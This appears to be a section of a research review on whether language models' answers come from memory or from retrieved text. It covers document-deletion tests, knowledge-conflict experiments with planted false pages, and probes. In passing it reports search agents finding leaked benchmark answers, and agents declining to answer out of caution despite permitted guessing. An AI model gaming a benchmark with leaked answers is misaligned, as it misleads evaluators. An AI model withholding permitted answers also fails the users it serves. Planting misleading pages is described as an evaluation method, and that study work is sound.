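Even with a fixed library, memory can still affect the comparison between models. GPT-5 may have beaten GPT-4.1 because it searches more skilfully, or because it knew more and so had a better idea of what to look for. But an experimenter can also use the labels to identify exactly which documents to delete.

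### Deleting the supporting documents

Fan and colleagues removed every evidence and gold document from the library and had six models search the rest. The search tool worked as usual, but nothing it returned could support the right answer. An agent that ignored these results and answered from memory should have matched its closed-book score.

Every model did worse than it had with no tools. The average pass@4 fell from 26.1% closed-book to 6.2%. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%, and Kimi-K2.6 scored 2.3%, less than a tenth of its closed-book score. Fan and colleagues conclude that agents use search mainly to confirm guesses, and that they drift away from good guesses when search doesn't confirm them.

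Caution may also have contributed to the collapse in scores. The closed-book prompt asked for a best guess, but the search prompt that most of the models received told them to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation. An agent that withheld a guess because it found no support for it was following those instructions. The scores count only right answers, so they don't distinguish refusals from mistakes. The two Kimi models had a different search prompt and their scores fell just as steeply, so this wording can't be the whole explanation. However, any agent that ran out of steps or space got a final request to answer from "all the information you have gathered so far", and the information in this library could not support the right answer.

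Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, give some idea of how strong this caution can be. They took BrowseComp-Plus questions that four open models had answered wrongly from memory and asked them again, with or without on-topic passages that lacked the answer. Qwen3.5 declined to answer 2% of the time without the passages and 42% with them, and Gemma's rate rose from 8.5% to 58%. gpt-oss hardly changed, and Nemotron almost never declined. The comparison is inexact because every run without passages reminded the model of its earlier answer, while some runs with passages did not. Declining was an improvement here because the remembered answers were wrong, but in the blocked library the same behaviour would have led the agents to give fewer right answers.

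Hard negatives can also lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to memory. In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026), the small model Phi-2 answered 52.5% of questions when it saw only the passage containing the answer, but 24.5% when 19 similar but useless passages were added. Replacing 15 of those 19 with less closely related passages raised the figure only to 30.5%, so much of the drop probably came from the amount of text. Current large models presumably cope much better, but they also had far more text to read in the blocked library.

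Models usually keep the correct answers they remember when they search. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) found that models answering scientific questions lost, on average, only 6.7% of the answers they had got right from memory once they began to retrieve documents. In the blocked library, by contrast, pass@4 fell by about three quarters. The remembered answers to BrowseComp questions were probably often uncertain guesses, and the library had no documents to support them. A cleaner version of the experiment would keep the search prompt, have the tool return nothing or pages on unrelated subjects, and count refusals separately from wrong answers.

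The blocked library is also evidence against the simplest version of the claim that agents already know the answers, because it removes all the supporting documents at once. With the library intact, Liu and colleagues measured 74.1% for GLM 5.1, 69.2% for Kimi K2.6 and 68.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, with one try per question. With the supporting documents deleted, none of the three got above 9.4% in four tries. The two groups used different scaffolds, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Most of the answers therefore depended on the documents, including many that the models could have guessed without them.

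Liu and colleagues found a similar result without deleting anything. On 366 questions, some of their six agents retrieved a gold document and others did not. Those that did were right 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that did not. But memory may have helped the successful agents find the document. An agent that suspects Idaho will search for Idaho, and is then much more likely to find the right page than an agent with no idea where to start. They acknowledge that their comparison cannot separate skill at writing queries from knowing what to ask about.

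### Tracing where queries come from

In their third experiment, Fan and colleagues checked where the key information in each query an agent sent to the BrowseComp-Plus library first appeared. Suppose an agent searches for "Idaho governor wedding year". The query is *model-originated* if "Idaho" first appeared in the agent's own reasoning, and *retrieval-originated* if it first appeared in a search result.

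For every model, more than half of the queries were model-originated, and the share passed 60% in the later rounds of a search. One would expect the share to fall if the agents were following leads, because they have more retrieved text to draw on as a search continues. When a search did return a supporting document, the agents used the evidence in their reasoning or answer within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time. Some of this apparent neglect may be harmless, because an agent has little reason to mention a page that repeats what it has already read. Liu and colleagues found that after an agent's first gold document, 58% to 74% of its further searches turned up no new evidence.

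Model-originated queries don't all come from memory. The model may have recalled something about Idaho, inferred the state from the clues, or tried one state after another. It may also have combined two search results to get a name that appears in neither. All of these count as model-originated, so the 60% is better read as an upper limit on the share of queries that came from parametric knowledge.

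*Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) describes a more mechanical measure, applied to a log of more than 14 million real search requests. Let *N* be the set of words in a query that were not in the previous query, and *E* the set of all words in the results so far. The measure is the share of new words that also appear in the results:

$$\frac{|N \cap E|}{|N|}$$

This approach doesn't require judging which information in a query is key. But it attributes any word that appears in the search results to those results, even if the model would have used that word anyway, so it can overstate the influence of retrieval.

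Even if most queries do start from the model's own ideas, that may be a sensible way to search, as long as the agent drops ideas that the evidence doesn't support. In *Explore Before Committing*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents working on BrowseComp used queries to pursue a specific candidate and how often they changed direction. Agents succeeded most when they did both. They succeeded only 25% of the time when they pursued specific candidates but rarely changed direction, and 26% when they changed direction often but had few specific candidates.

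Zhou and colleagues then built an agent that first writes down up to five hypotheses and investigates each separately. On a small subset of BrowseComp, this raised Qwen3.5-122B's score from 46.7% to 60.0%. Most of the gain probably came from the extra attempts, since running the ordinary agent five times and keeping its most confident answer gave 58.3%. Still, starting from hypotheses did not lower the score, and it took fewer searches than five full runs.

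The share of model-originated queries doesn't distinguish an agent that tests its guesses from one that defends them. On the Idaho question, Kimi K2.6 tested one state after another against the clues and arrived at Idaho after 37 searches. GLM 5.1 misread a clue about a neighbouring country, settled on the Indian state of Uttarakhand and explained away everything that didn't fit. After 38 searches it wrongly answered with a Himalayan bird. Both agents were testing candidates of their own, but only Kimi gave up the ones that failed. GLM's quicker commitment helped on other questions. It was right on 109 questions that Kimi got wrong, while Kimi was right on 68 that GLM got wrong.

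### Questions from the last 90 days

To measure search without help from memory, Fan and colleagues wrote 335 new questions, each of which needs at least one fact less than 90 days old. They started from databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports results and earthquakes, and left out widely reported events that a model might have learned late in training. One question leads from a vulnerability disclosed in 2026 to an older one in an email marketing tool, and asks for the older one's year (2020). A model may have that answer in its weights, but it needs the recent clue to identify the older vulnerability.

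Checkers searched for older pages that could replace the recent ones and removed any question that did not need recent information. They also removed questions that any of three people could solve within 30 minutes. Every model scored below 2% closed-book, so they could answer almost none of the remaining questions from memory.

With search tools, the 11 models averaged between 28.0% and 43.2% over four tries on the new questions, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The drops ranged from 13.8 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 35.8 for ByteDance's Seed 2.0. The paper's abstract gives a range of 25 to 40, which does not match its table. Human searchers, who had to work at least two hours before giving up, solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones. Fan and colleagues infer that the two sets are equally difficult and that the models' scores fell because their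 memory no longer helped.

If that is right, the models that knew the most BrowseComp answers should have lost the most. The figures for the six models from the deletion experiment hardly show this:

| Model | Closed-book, any of four tries (BrowseComp-Plus) | With search (BrowseComp) | With search (LiveBrowseComp) | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |
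| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 |

MiniMax could answer more than twice as many questions closed-book as Kimi-K2.5, but its score fell by only two points more. GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had nearly the same closed-book score, yet their drops differed by 11 points. Memory may help in ways that a closed-book score doesn't measure, such as by suggesting where to look when the model can't name the answer. But something else probably also contributed to the drops.

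Several explanations are possible. All the models used the same search tool, which may cover obscure pages from the last few weeks less well than older ones. People with an ordinary browser can get around that more easily, so equal human scores don't guarantee that the questions are equally hard for agents. Developers also train agents on practice questions written in the style of BrowseComp, and some agents find leaked BrowseComp answers online. Both would inflate the older scores.

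The number of searches is better evidence for the memory explanation. On BrowseComp, agents solved many questions in very few search rounds, as one would expect if they already suspected the answer. They solved few of the new questions that quickly.

Fan and colleagues also argue that rankings on older tests no longer predict how well agents search. DeepSeek v3.2 ranked last of the 11 models on BrowseComp but sixth on LiveBrowseComp, while GLM 5.1 fell from fourth to seventh. They report a rank correlation (which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order) of 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-ZH, and 0.74 between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp. The correlation between the scores themselves is 0.79 for the first pair and 0.53 for the second.

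With so few models, one of them can account for most of the change. Without DeepSeek v3.2, the published scores give a rank correlation of 0.92 between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp, higher than the 0.86 for BrowseComp-ZH. GPT-5.4, Seed 2.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 take the top three places on both BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp. Memory very likely inflates BrowseComp scores, but these results give little evidence that it has changed which agents rank highest.

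Like Kale's recent questions, LiveBrowseComp will lose its advantage as newer models come out. One of the films used in its questions dates from 2 March 2026, which the training data of Gemini 3.6 Flash may already cover. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) tries to stay current by having AI agents write new questions from the live web and retire old ones, without the human checkers LiveBrowseComp used. *SearchArt* (2026) builds practice questions for training agents, and a question passes its first check only if a model fails it closed-book on every one of several tries. A model with broader knowledge than the one used in the check may still be able to answer some of the questions that pass.

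## Giving the assistant a document that contradicts its memory

If a page about France lists Paris as the capital and the model would answer "Paris" from its weights anyway, the answer doesn't show which source the model used. An evaluator who controls the page can distinguish the two sources by changing the capital on it to Lyon. A model that then answers "Lyon" almost certainly took the name from the page, and one that answers "Paris" probably took it from its weights. Researchers use the term *knowledge conflict* for cases where supplied text contradicts what the model would answer from its weights.

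### Counting which source wins

The evaluator first asks each question closed-book and keeps the ones the model answers consistently. For each of these, the evaluator writes a document that supports a different answer and gives it to the model with the question. The evaluator then counts how often the model gives the original answer, the substituted answer or something else.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, turned these counts into a *memorization ratio*. If $p_o$ is the share of original answers and $p_s$ the share of substituted ones, the ratio is

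$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

A model that gives 25 original answers, 60 substituted ones and 15 others has a ratio of 25/85, or 29%. The 15 other answers are not counted. A model with 5 original answers, 12 substituted ones and 83 others would have the same ratio, even though it rarely followed either source. The ratio can be badly misleading unless the share of other answers appears beside it.

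In the first step, Longpre and colleagues kept the questions that a model answered correctly when given the unaltered passage, rather than testing it closed-book. The model may have read some of those answers off the passage without already knowing them, in which case the altered passage doesn't contradict anything in its memory.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about the capital of Poland, and did the same with other kinds of fact. When a prompt named the wrong author of a book, several of the smaller models almost never gave the right one. But those models could not name a single author without the false statement either, so their wrong answers don't show that the text overrode what they knew.

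### Why the early results disagreed

Longpre and colleagues replaced names in passages so that the passages contradicted what models had learned in training. In a passage about the First World War, they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan", so that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, and then asked whom the United States had fought. They tested versions of a language model called T5 that they had trained to answer questions from a retrieved passage. When a name had been swapped, models trained on questions from Google users gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and models trained on questions about news articles did so up to 75% of the time. On questions whose answers had appeared in training, the memorization ratio, which measures how often a model gives the original answer rather than the substitute, rose from under 15% for the smallest model to at least 50% for the largest.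 They concluded that models relied too much on memory.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the swapped names had made the edits easy to detect. A swap can produce a sentence such as "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", in which every other detail still fits Washington. They tested eight newer models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the models tended to keep their own answers when the text contained a swapped name. They also had ChatGPT write passages from scratch in support of a false answer. One passage presents Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France, citing a royal palace there and a mention on the government's website. When two such passages were the only evidence a model had, the memorization ratio was only 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4.

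The clumsy edits probably don't explain the whole difference, because training had also made the T5 models rely less on their passages. Longpre and colleagues had trained them on whatever passage a search program ranked first, and some of those passages did not contain the answer. Models trained on less relevant passages answered from memory more often. When the researchers added altered passages to the training data, the memorization ratio on one set of questions fell from 27.1% to 1.9%. The ratio therefore depends on how a developer trained the model as well as on the facts it memorized.

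The number of passages matters too. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) describes systems that read many passages at once. Between 2% and 15% memorization remained even after the researchers altered every passage. When they altered only some, the systems tended to give the original answer.

In all these experiments the researchers altered or invented the conflicting documents, whereas search is meant to give a model real documents that can correct its mistakes. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) gave models real documents containing the right answers to questions the models had answered wrongly closed-book. For example, a model answered that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, and the document gave the correct disease, cholera. Three open models kept their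 wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions.

On average, Llama2-7B kept its wrong answer 1.6% of the time, switched to the right one 77.0% of the time, and gave a new wrong answer 21.3% of the time. Its memorization ratio would be about 2%, which makes its reading look nearly perfect because the ratio leaves out the new wrong answers.

A wrong answer is also more likely to be a guess, and a document presumably overrides a guess more easily than a fact the model has seen thousands of times. Some later evidence supports this. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, found that Llama 4 Maverick followed a false document on 83% of the questions it had got wrong closed-book and on 57% of those it had got right. The other four models showed much smaller gaps, or none, so guessing may explain only part of Kortukov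 and colleagues' result.

### What favours memory and what favours the document

Newer experiments keep the fact the same and change what surrounds it. The instruction in the prompt often has the largest effect. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) used the same conflicts in five kinds of task, some requiring the passage, some the model's own knowledge and some both. One conflict concerned what caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. From memory, a model might attribute them to a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact, while a plausible passage attributed them to the gravity of Mars and an implausible one to a dance party.

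When told to ignore the passage, GPT-5.2 gave its own answer 89.2% of the time if the passage agreed with that answer, 71.8% if the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% if the contradiction was plausible. When told to use only the passage, it was about 31 percentage points less accurate with an implausible contradiction than with a passage that agreed. Telling a model which source to use therefore doesn't reliably stop it from using the other. However, the plausible contradictions came from collections of questions with more than one acceptable answer, so a model that changed its answer was not necessarily wrong to do so.

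Jeripity Venkata argues that earlier researchers had been comparing three different situations, or *regimes*. In the first, the model sees only the document, and the quality of the document decides the result. In the second, the model has already stated its own answer, and the result depends mostly on how well it knows the fact. In the third, the instruction tells the model which source to use. Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 450 questions in the first two regimes and on 100 of the same kind in the third. The document was a single sentence that stated a wrong answer. The table gives the share of questions on which each model repeated that answer.

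| Model | Document alone | After stating its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 63% |

Jeripity Venkata's own figures for the last column are higher, from 6% to 71%, because they leave out the many replies that matched neither answer. Claude's 100 replies work out to 5 that gave the planted answer, 61 that gave its original answer and 34 that gave neither. Its memorization ratio is as high as 92% because the ratio leaves out those 34.

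The middle column may partly reflect the prompt's wording, because the planted sentence there was introduced with "New source disagrees", which warns the model that something is wrong. When Jeripity Venkata instead reminded GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer within a single message, without that warning, the model followed the document 98.2% of the time. The drop to 84.0% could come from the warning, from having the model's own answer as a separate turn in the conversation, or from both. The prompt in the last column also said that the document might contain errors. The differences between the regimes are a good reason not to compare results from different set-ups, but the experiment doesn't show that models handle conflicts in three distinct ways.

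How well the model knows the fact also matters, at least in some set-ups. After stating its own answer, Claude switched to the planted one on 95% of the questions about obscure subjects and 72% of those about famous ones. Fouilhé and colleagues found a similar effect of fame in 17 of their 31 models, but not in Qwen3-32B, the largest. Larger models generally kept their own answers more often, with wide differences between families. The later training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant made one family rely more on memory and another more on the prompt.

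The wording of the prompt also affects whether a model gives the document's answer or the one it remembers. Every model in the study by Fouilhé and colleagues was more likely to give the false answer when a fluent passage supported it than when the prompt only stated it. Adding a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the rate at which one small model repeated the statement from 29% to 93%, but lowered the rate in many other models. Rephrasing the question, for instance from "What is the capital of Poland?" to "Of course, the capital of Poland is", changed how often a model gave its remembered answer by up to 95 percentage points. Because these effects are so large, a result from one wording is weak evidence of how the model behaves in general.

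A claim's stated authority can have nearly as strong an effect. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) found that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, went along with the claim 90% of the time when told the grass was "definitely purple" and 14% of the time when told this was an unverified rumour. Changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" made almost no difference, so the model was not responding to just any confident word.

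Besides its memory and any document, an assistant usually has a third source of information, the user. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on multiple-choice questions about common sense and arithmetic. The researchers added short claims credited to the user, to a document, to both or to neither, and estimated how much each source affected the odds of a right answer. For GPT-4o on the common-sense questions, a correct claim from the user multiplied the odds by about 7.9 and one from a document by about 10.5. Documents had more influence than users in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set, though the difference was usually small.

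Most of the models were also poor at telling correct claims from incorrect ones. On average, they adopted a document's correct answer 90% of the time when their own was wrong, but kept their own correct answer only 31% of the time when the document was wrong. They kept it somewhat more often, 41% of the time, when the wrong claim came from the user.

### What a conflict can show about the source

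When a model repeats a planted answer that it would never give otherwise, that is about the clearest sign an evaluator can get from the answer's text that the model relied on the document. For example, if a model says that the United States fought Taiwan in 1917, an evaluator can tell that "Taiwan" came from the document without looking inside the network.

A model that gives the original answer despite an altered document may have inferred it from clues left in the document rather than remembered it. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on documents altered to mislead it. It answered 44.7% of the questions correctly closed-book and 63.0% with the misleading documents. Even when the alteration was a swapped name, it scored 58.4%, compared with 43.7% closed-book. Memory alone is unlikely to explain the correct answers that the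 model failed to give closed-book. It probably worked some of them out from the rest of the document, as a person could work out "Washington" from a mention of the monument. An evaluator who attributed all of them to memory would overestimate what the model knows.

The more basic limitation is that the test shows which source the model follows when the two disagree, while the evaluator usually wants to know which one it uses when they agree. Suppose two models both answer "Lyon" whenever the page says Lyon. One copies the page without recalling anything from its weights. The other recalls "Paris" first, then uses the page's answer if the two differ. Both have a memorization ratio of zero, so a conflict test can't tell them apart. Yet when the page says "Paris", the first model takes its answer from the page, while the second has already recalled it. A probe (a small program that reads a network's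 internal activity) may have the same problem if researchers train it only on conflicts.

An answer that contradicts the page also doesn't show that the model usually relies on memory. A model that answers "Paris" despite the page may have read the page, found it absurd and rejected it. It might not have fallen back on memory if the page had been accurate. Chen and colleagues make a similar point using the belief that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. If a retrieved page contains this claim and the model disagrees, the model may have noticed the conflict, ignored the page, or repeated what it remembered.

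A contradiction can also set off behaviour that an ordinary document would not. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on questions that all of them could answer without help. The models usually adopted the answer in the planted document. About a third of responses pointed out the conflict, and in those the models were much more likely to keep their own answer. They resisted most on a set of overtly false passages.

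Pointing out a conflict may have helped the models keep their answers, or they may have both pointed out the conflict and kept their answers on the facts they knew best. An obviously false document tends to prompt a correction, so the test measures how well the model detects errors. A small, believable change, such as a different year or score, comes closer to showing how the model treats documents in ordinary use.

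### Running the test on a deployed assistant

The simplest way to test a consumer app is to upload a file. Suppose the test fact is that Spain beat England 2-1 in the Euro 2024 final. The evaluator turns off search and memory and asks for the score in several fresh chats, to check that the assistant gives 2-1 without help. In another set of fresh chats, the evaluator uploads a short match report with the score changed to 3-1 and asks the question in the same words. A third set uses the report with the correct score, to show how often the assistant says 3-1 even without the altered report.

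The request needs careful wording because it can affect which source the assistant uses. "What was the score?" leaves that choice to the assistant, but "What was the score according to the file?" does not. A file, a pasted paragraph and a web page may also have different effects. Li and colleagues found that models weighed a claim differently when it came from a document than when it came from the user, and an assistant may treat text pasted into a message as the user's own claim.

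An answer of 2-1 could also mean that the model never received the altered line, since an app may give it only parts of a long file. Using a file of a few sentences makes this less likely. The evaluator can also open a separate chat and ask the assistant to quote the sentence with the score.

Scoring is easy when the planted answer is a distinctive number or name that a text search can find. Using another model as the grader is riskier because its own memorized knowledge can affect its grading. Sun and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-4o graded an answer about toothache against the official one, which was simply that home treatment is possible. The answer agreed with this but also repeated the passage's advice to use sandpaper and motor oil, and GPT-4o marked it wrong because that advice was dangerous.

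To test search itself, an evaluator can put the altered match report on a web page and let the assistant find it. This is much harder to control, because the test needs a fact the model learned in training, and such facts are usually on many other pages. A search for the Euro 2024 final will return dozens of reports with the right score. If the assistant answers 2-1, the answer may have come from its weights or from any of those reports, so the memorization ratio no longer measures memory. An obscure fact would have fewer competing pages, but the model is less likely to have learned it.

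One extra page can change the result. When Xie and colleagues put a passage that agreed with the model beside one that contradicted it, the memorization ratio rose from 3.7% to 43.0% for ChatGPT and from 8.9% to 65.4% for GPT-4. The order of the passages also strongly affected some models, and a search engine may change that order from day to day.

An irrelevant page can make a model look as if it had nothing in memory. When ChatGPT was given a single irrelevant passage and the option to say it was uncertain, it repeated its closed-book answer only 9.8% of the time and chose "uncertain" 72.0% of the time.

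The web also contains conflicts that no evaluator planted. Liu and Roth (2025), in *Conflicts in Texts*, cite a finding that 25% of unambiguous factual questions put to Google return conflicting evidence. A single page can also contain both answers. In one of Kortukov and colleagues' examples, a model wrongly answered that Beyoncé was the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show. It kept that answer when given a document that named Coldplay as the headliner and mentioned Beyoncé as a guest. In their experiments, models were more likely to keep a wrong answer when it also appeared somewhere in the document. A planted page should therefore not contain the original answer anywhere, including in headlines and links.

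Giving the assistant the page's address and asking it to open that page avoids most of the competition from other pages, provided it doesn't then search for more. But this tests how the assistant treats a page the user recommended, which it may trust more than one it found itself.

An evaluator who owns the page can also switch it between the true and the altered score and compare how often the assistant says 3-1. This requires many runs because the other search results will vary. The evaluator also needs to confirm that the assistant received the current version, since a search tool that uses stored copies may still return the old one. A false page can mislead people and end up in training data, so the altered fact should be harmless, and the evaluator should take the page down after the test.

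## Reading the source of an answer from a model's internal states

The text of an answer often doesn't show whether the model already knew it or looked it up, but the calculations that produced it may. Researchers who run a model on their own computers can record those calculations and look for a pattern that goes with each source. In principle, this could identify the source in cases where removal tests and planted contradictions cannot, including when the retrieved page and the model's weights would give the same answer.

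### Hidden states and probes

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model used in several of the experiments below, has 32 layers. After each layer, every token has a *hidden state*, a list of 4,096 numbers that encodes what the network has computed so far about that token and the text before it. Leaving aside some rescaling, each layer updates the list by addition:

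$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$. The term $a_\ell$ comes from *attention*, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The term $m_\ell$ comes from a small network that works on one token at a time and seems to store many of the model's facts. A fact on a retrieved page can reach the answer only through attention, because nothing else moves information between tokens. But a fact from the weights may also pass through attention, so the use of attention doesn't identify the source.

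No single number in the list means "from the page". To find a pattern across all of them, researchers train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight of its own and adds up the results:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1, which is the estimated probability that the answer came from the model's memory. The researchers collect hidden states from many answers whose source they know, then adjust *w* and *b* to fit the estimates to those sources. The language model itself stays unchanged.

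The main difficulty in training a probe is getting answers whose source is known. A probe learns whatever separates the examples answered from the model's own knowledge from those it looked up, which may not be the source.

### Probes trained on contradictions

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, used planted contradictions to label whether a model's answer came from its parametric knowledge or from the context. They had a model complete statements such as "Elvis Presley is a citizen of" and counted its answer as parametric knowledge, even if it was false. They then put a contradictory sentence in front, such as "Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan", with an answer to which the model assigned a very low probability. If the model now answered "Japan", they labelled the example as context. If it repeated its original answer, they labelled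 the example as parametric knowledge. They discarded all other examples.

Probes were trained on four models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, and each probe was tested on a type of fact that was missing from its training examples. The best probe was right 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It used a middle layer of Pythia-1.4B at the last token before the answer. Probes that used only the first token of the prompt, which comes before the contradiction, did no better than chance.

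The first-token result is a useful check, but it doesn't rule out every other explanation. By the end of the prompt, the network has processed the subject's whole name and may have encoded how famous the subject is. Tighidet and colleagues found that models kept their own answers more often for subjects that appear often in training text, so a probe that detected only fame would also beat chance.

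A bigger problem, which limits all conflict tests, is that every example contains a contradiction. The probe may only detect whether the model accepts or rejects a false statement, and its output may mean little when a page agrees with what the model learned in training. Brink and colleagues make this objection to conflict-based methods in general. Tighidet and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only prompts with a contradiction and that they found a correlation rather than a mechanism.

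### Attention heads that carry memory or context

Researchers have also used conflicts between a prompt and a model's memory to find which parts of the network contribute to each answer. Each layer's attention consists of several *heads*, which select and pass on different information. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) estimates how much each head contributes to the remembered answer and to the one in the prompt. The researchers called the top 5% for the remembered answer *memory heads* and the top 5% for the prompt's answer *context heads*, and found both kinds in the middle and later layers.

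Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that heads don't always keep these roles. An evaluator therefore can't reliably trace an answer by checking which kind of head contributed more to it. They switched off heads in a small model, Gemma-2b, while it answered questions about capital cities. Switching off one head raised the probability of the false capital by 13 percentage points when a single sentence had stated it, but lowered it by 17 points when a coherent paragraph had argued for it. Two of the four most influential heads reversed their effect between these conditions.

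Heads also interfere with one another. With the coherent paragraphs, the probability of the true capital was 3%. It rose to 24% when Li, Chen and Tong switched off the three most effective heads, but only to 14% when they switched off ten. They could still steer models towards either source by choosing heads whose effect stayed the same across kinds of conflict. But steering an answer is easier to check than tracing its source, because the researcher can see whether the answer changed.

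Some heads seem to handle supplied text even when it doesn't contradict anything. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) calls these *entrainment heads* and criticises earlier work for studying each head in isolation. All this is hard to reconcile with Zhao and colleagues' finding, mentioned earlier, that signals from memory and from supplied text travel through largely separate parts of the network. The separation may hold only for some kinds of prompt.

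Findings are more consistent about which layers reveal the model's choice between a remembered answer and a supplied one. Fouilhé and colleagues converted the hidden states at each layer directly into word predictions, a technique called the *logit lens*. In every model family they studied, a clear preference for either answer appeared only in the second half of the layers.

### Probes trained without contradictions

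To avoid the conflict problem, Brink and colleagues built examples in which only one source could supply the answer. Their procedure, AttriWiki, starts with the test described earlier, in which a model tries to supply a name that has been withheld from a Wikipedia passage. For a passage about the Battle of Evesham in 1265, the name might be Henry III, the king of England at the time. The model gets three prompts: a direct question, the same question within a dialogue, and the passage cut off just before his name. If the model produces the name in response to any of them, it counts as knowing it.

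What happens next depends on the result:

- If the model knows the name, another model (GPT-4o-mini) deletes every mention of it from the passage. The target model then has to recall it.
- If the model doesn't know the name, the name stays in the passage, and GPT-4o-mini deletes a different one. The target model then has to read it.

Both versions end with an unfinished sentence that the name would complete. Deleting something in both cases keeps the probe from using signs of editing as a clue. The knowledge test is generous because if a name the model knew slipped into the second group, the model could either read it or recall it, and the label would be unreliable.

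Brink and colleagues collected roughly 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their main probe blends the hidden states from all layers before classifying them:

$$\bar{h} = \sum_{\ell} \alpha_\ell h_\ell, \qquad p = \sigma(w \cdot \bar{h} + b)$$

The layer weights $\alpha_\ell$ are positive, sum to 1, and are trained together with *w* and *b*. The largest weights were on layers 14 to 21, in models with 28 or 32 layers.

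They scored the probes by macro-F1, which weights both sources equally, so a probe can't score well by always choosing the more common one. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives about 0.5. A probe that used only the final layer scored 0.84 to 0.90, and the blended version scored 0.91 to 0.96. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network added about 0.01, for a best score of 0.96. Scores were higher at the last token of the name than at the first token of the answer.

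Part of this success could come from the passages themselves, since names that a model knows tend to come from different kinds of articles than names it doesn't know. Brink and colleagues therefore trained classifiers on the text alone, and these scored 0.65 to 0.67. Passages with unknown names used more phrases such as "born in", while those with known names used more general encyclopedic words. The probes still have a large advantage over the text classifiers, about 0.3.

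The probes also worked on other material without further training. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, Brink and colleagues kept only the questions that a model got wrong without the paragraph, so the right label was always context. On WebQuestions, which has no paragraphs, the right label was always memory. Accuracy was between 92% and nearly 100%. A probe that only detected whether a paragraph was present would do just as well on these two sets, so Brink and colleagues also paired questions the model could answer from memory with unrelated paragraphs. The probe classified 92% of those answers as memory.

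On the conflict examples from Tighidet and colleagues, the AttriWiki probes outperformed probes trained on that kind of example, scoring 0.77 to 0.81 compared with 0.64 to 0.76. The comparison somewhat favours AttriWiki, because its probes used the first token of the answer, while the others stopped at the end of the prompt. The AttriWiki probes did poorly on facts about companies and their products, which are almost absent from their training examples, scoring 0.37 to 0.63.

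### When the page and the weights agree

A probe would be most useful to an evaluator for overdetermined answers, which the model could have either recalled or read, such as "Paris" when the input includes a page about France. Brink and colleagues tested a probe on SQuAD questions that the models could answer with or without the paragraph. It classified 87.1% of the answers as coming from the context, which they take to mean that models mostly read the answer when they could also recall it.

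That may be right, but the 87.1% can't be checked because nobody knows the true source of those answers. The result does show that the probe isn't just detecting whether the model knows a fact, since the models knew all of these. But in AttriWiki's training data, the passage always contains the answer in examples labeled context and never in examples labeled memory. The probe may therefore have learned to detect that the answer is in the input, whether or not the model used it.

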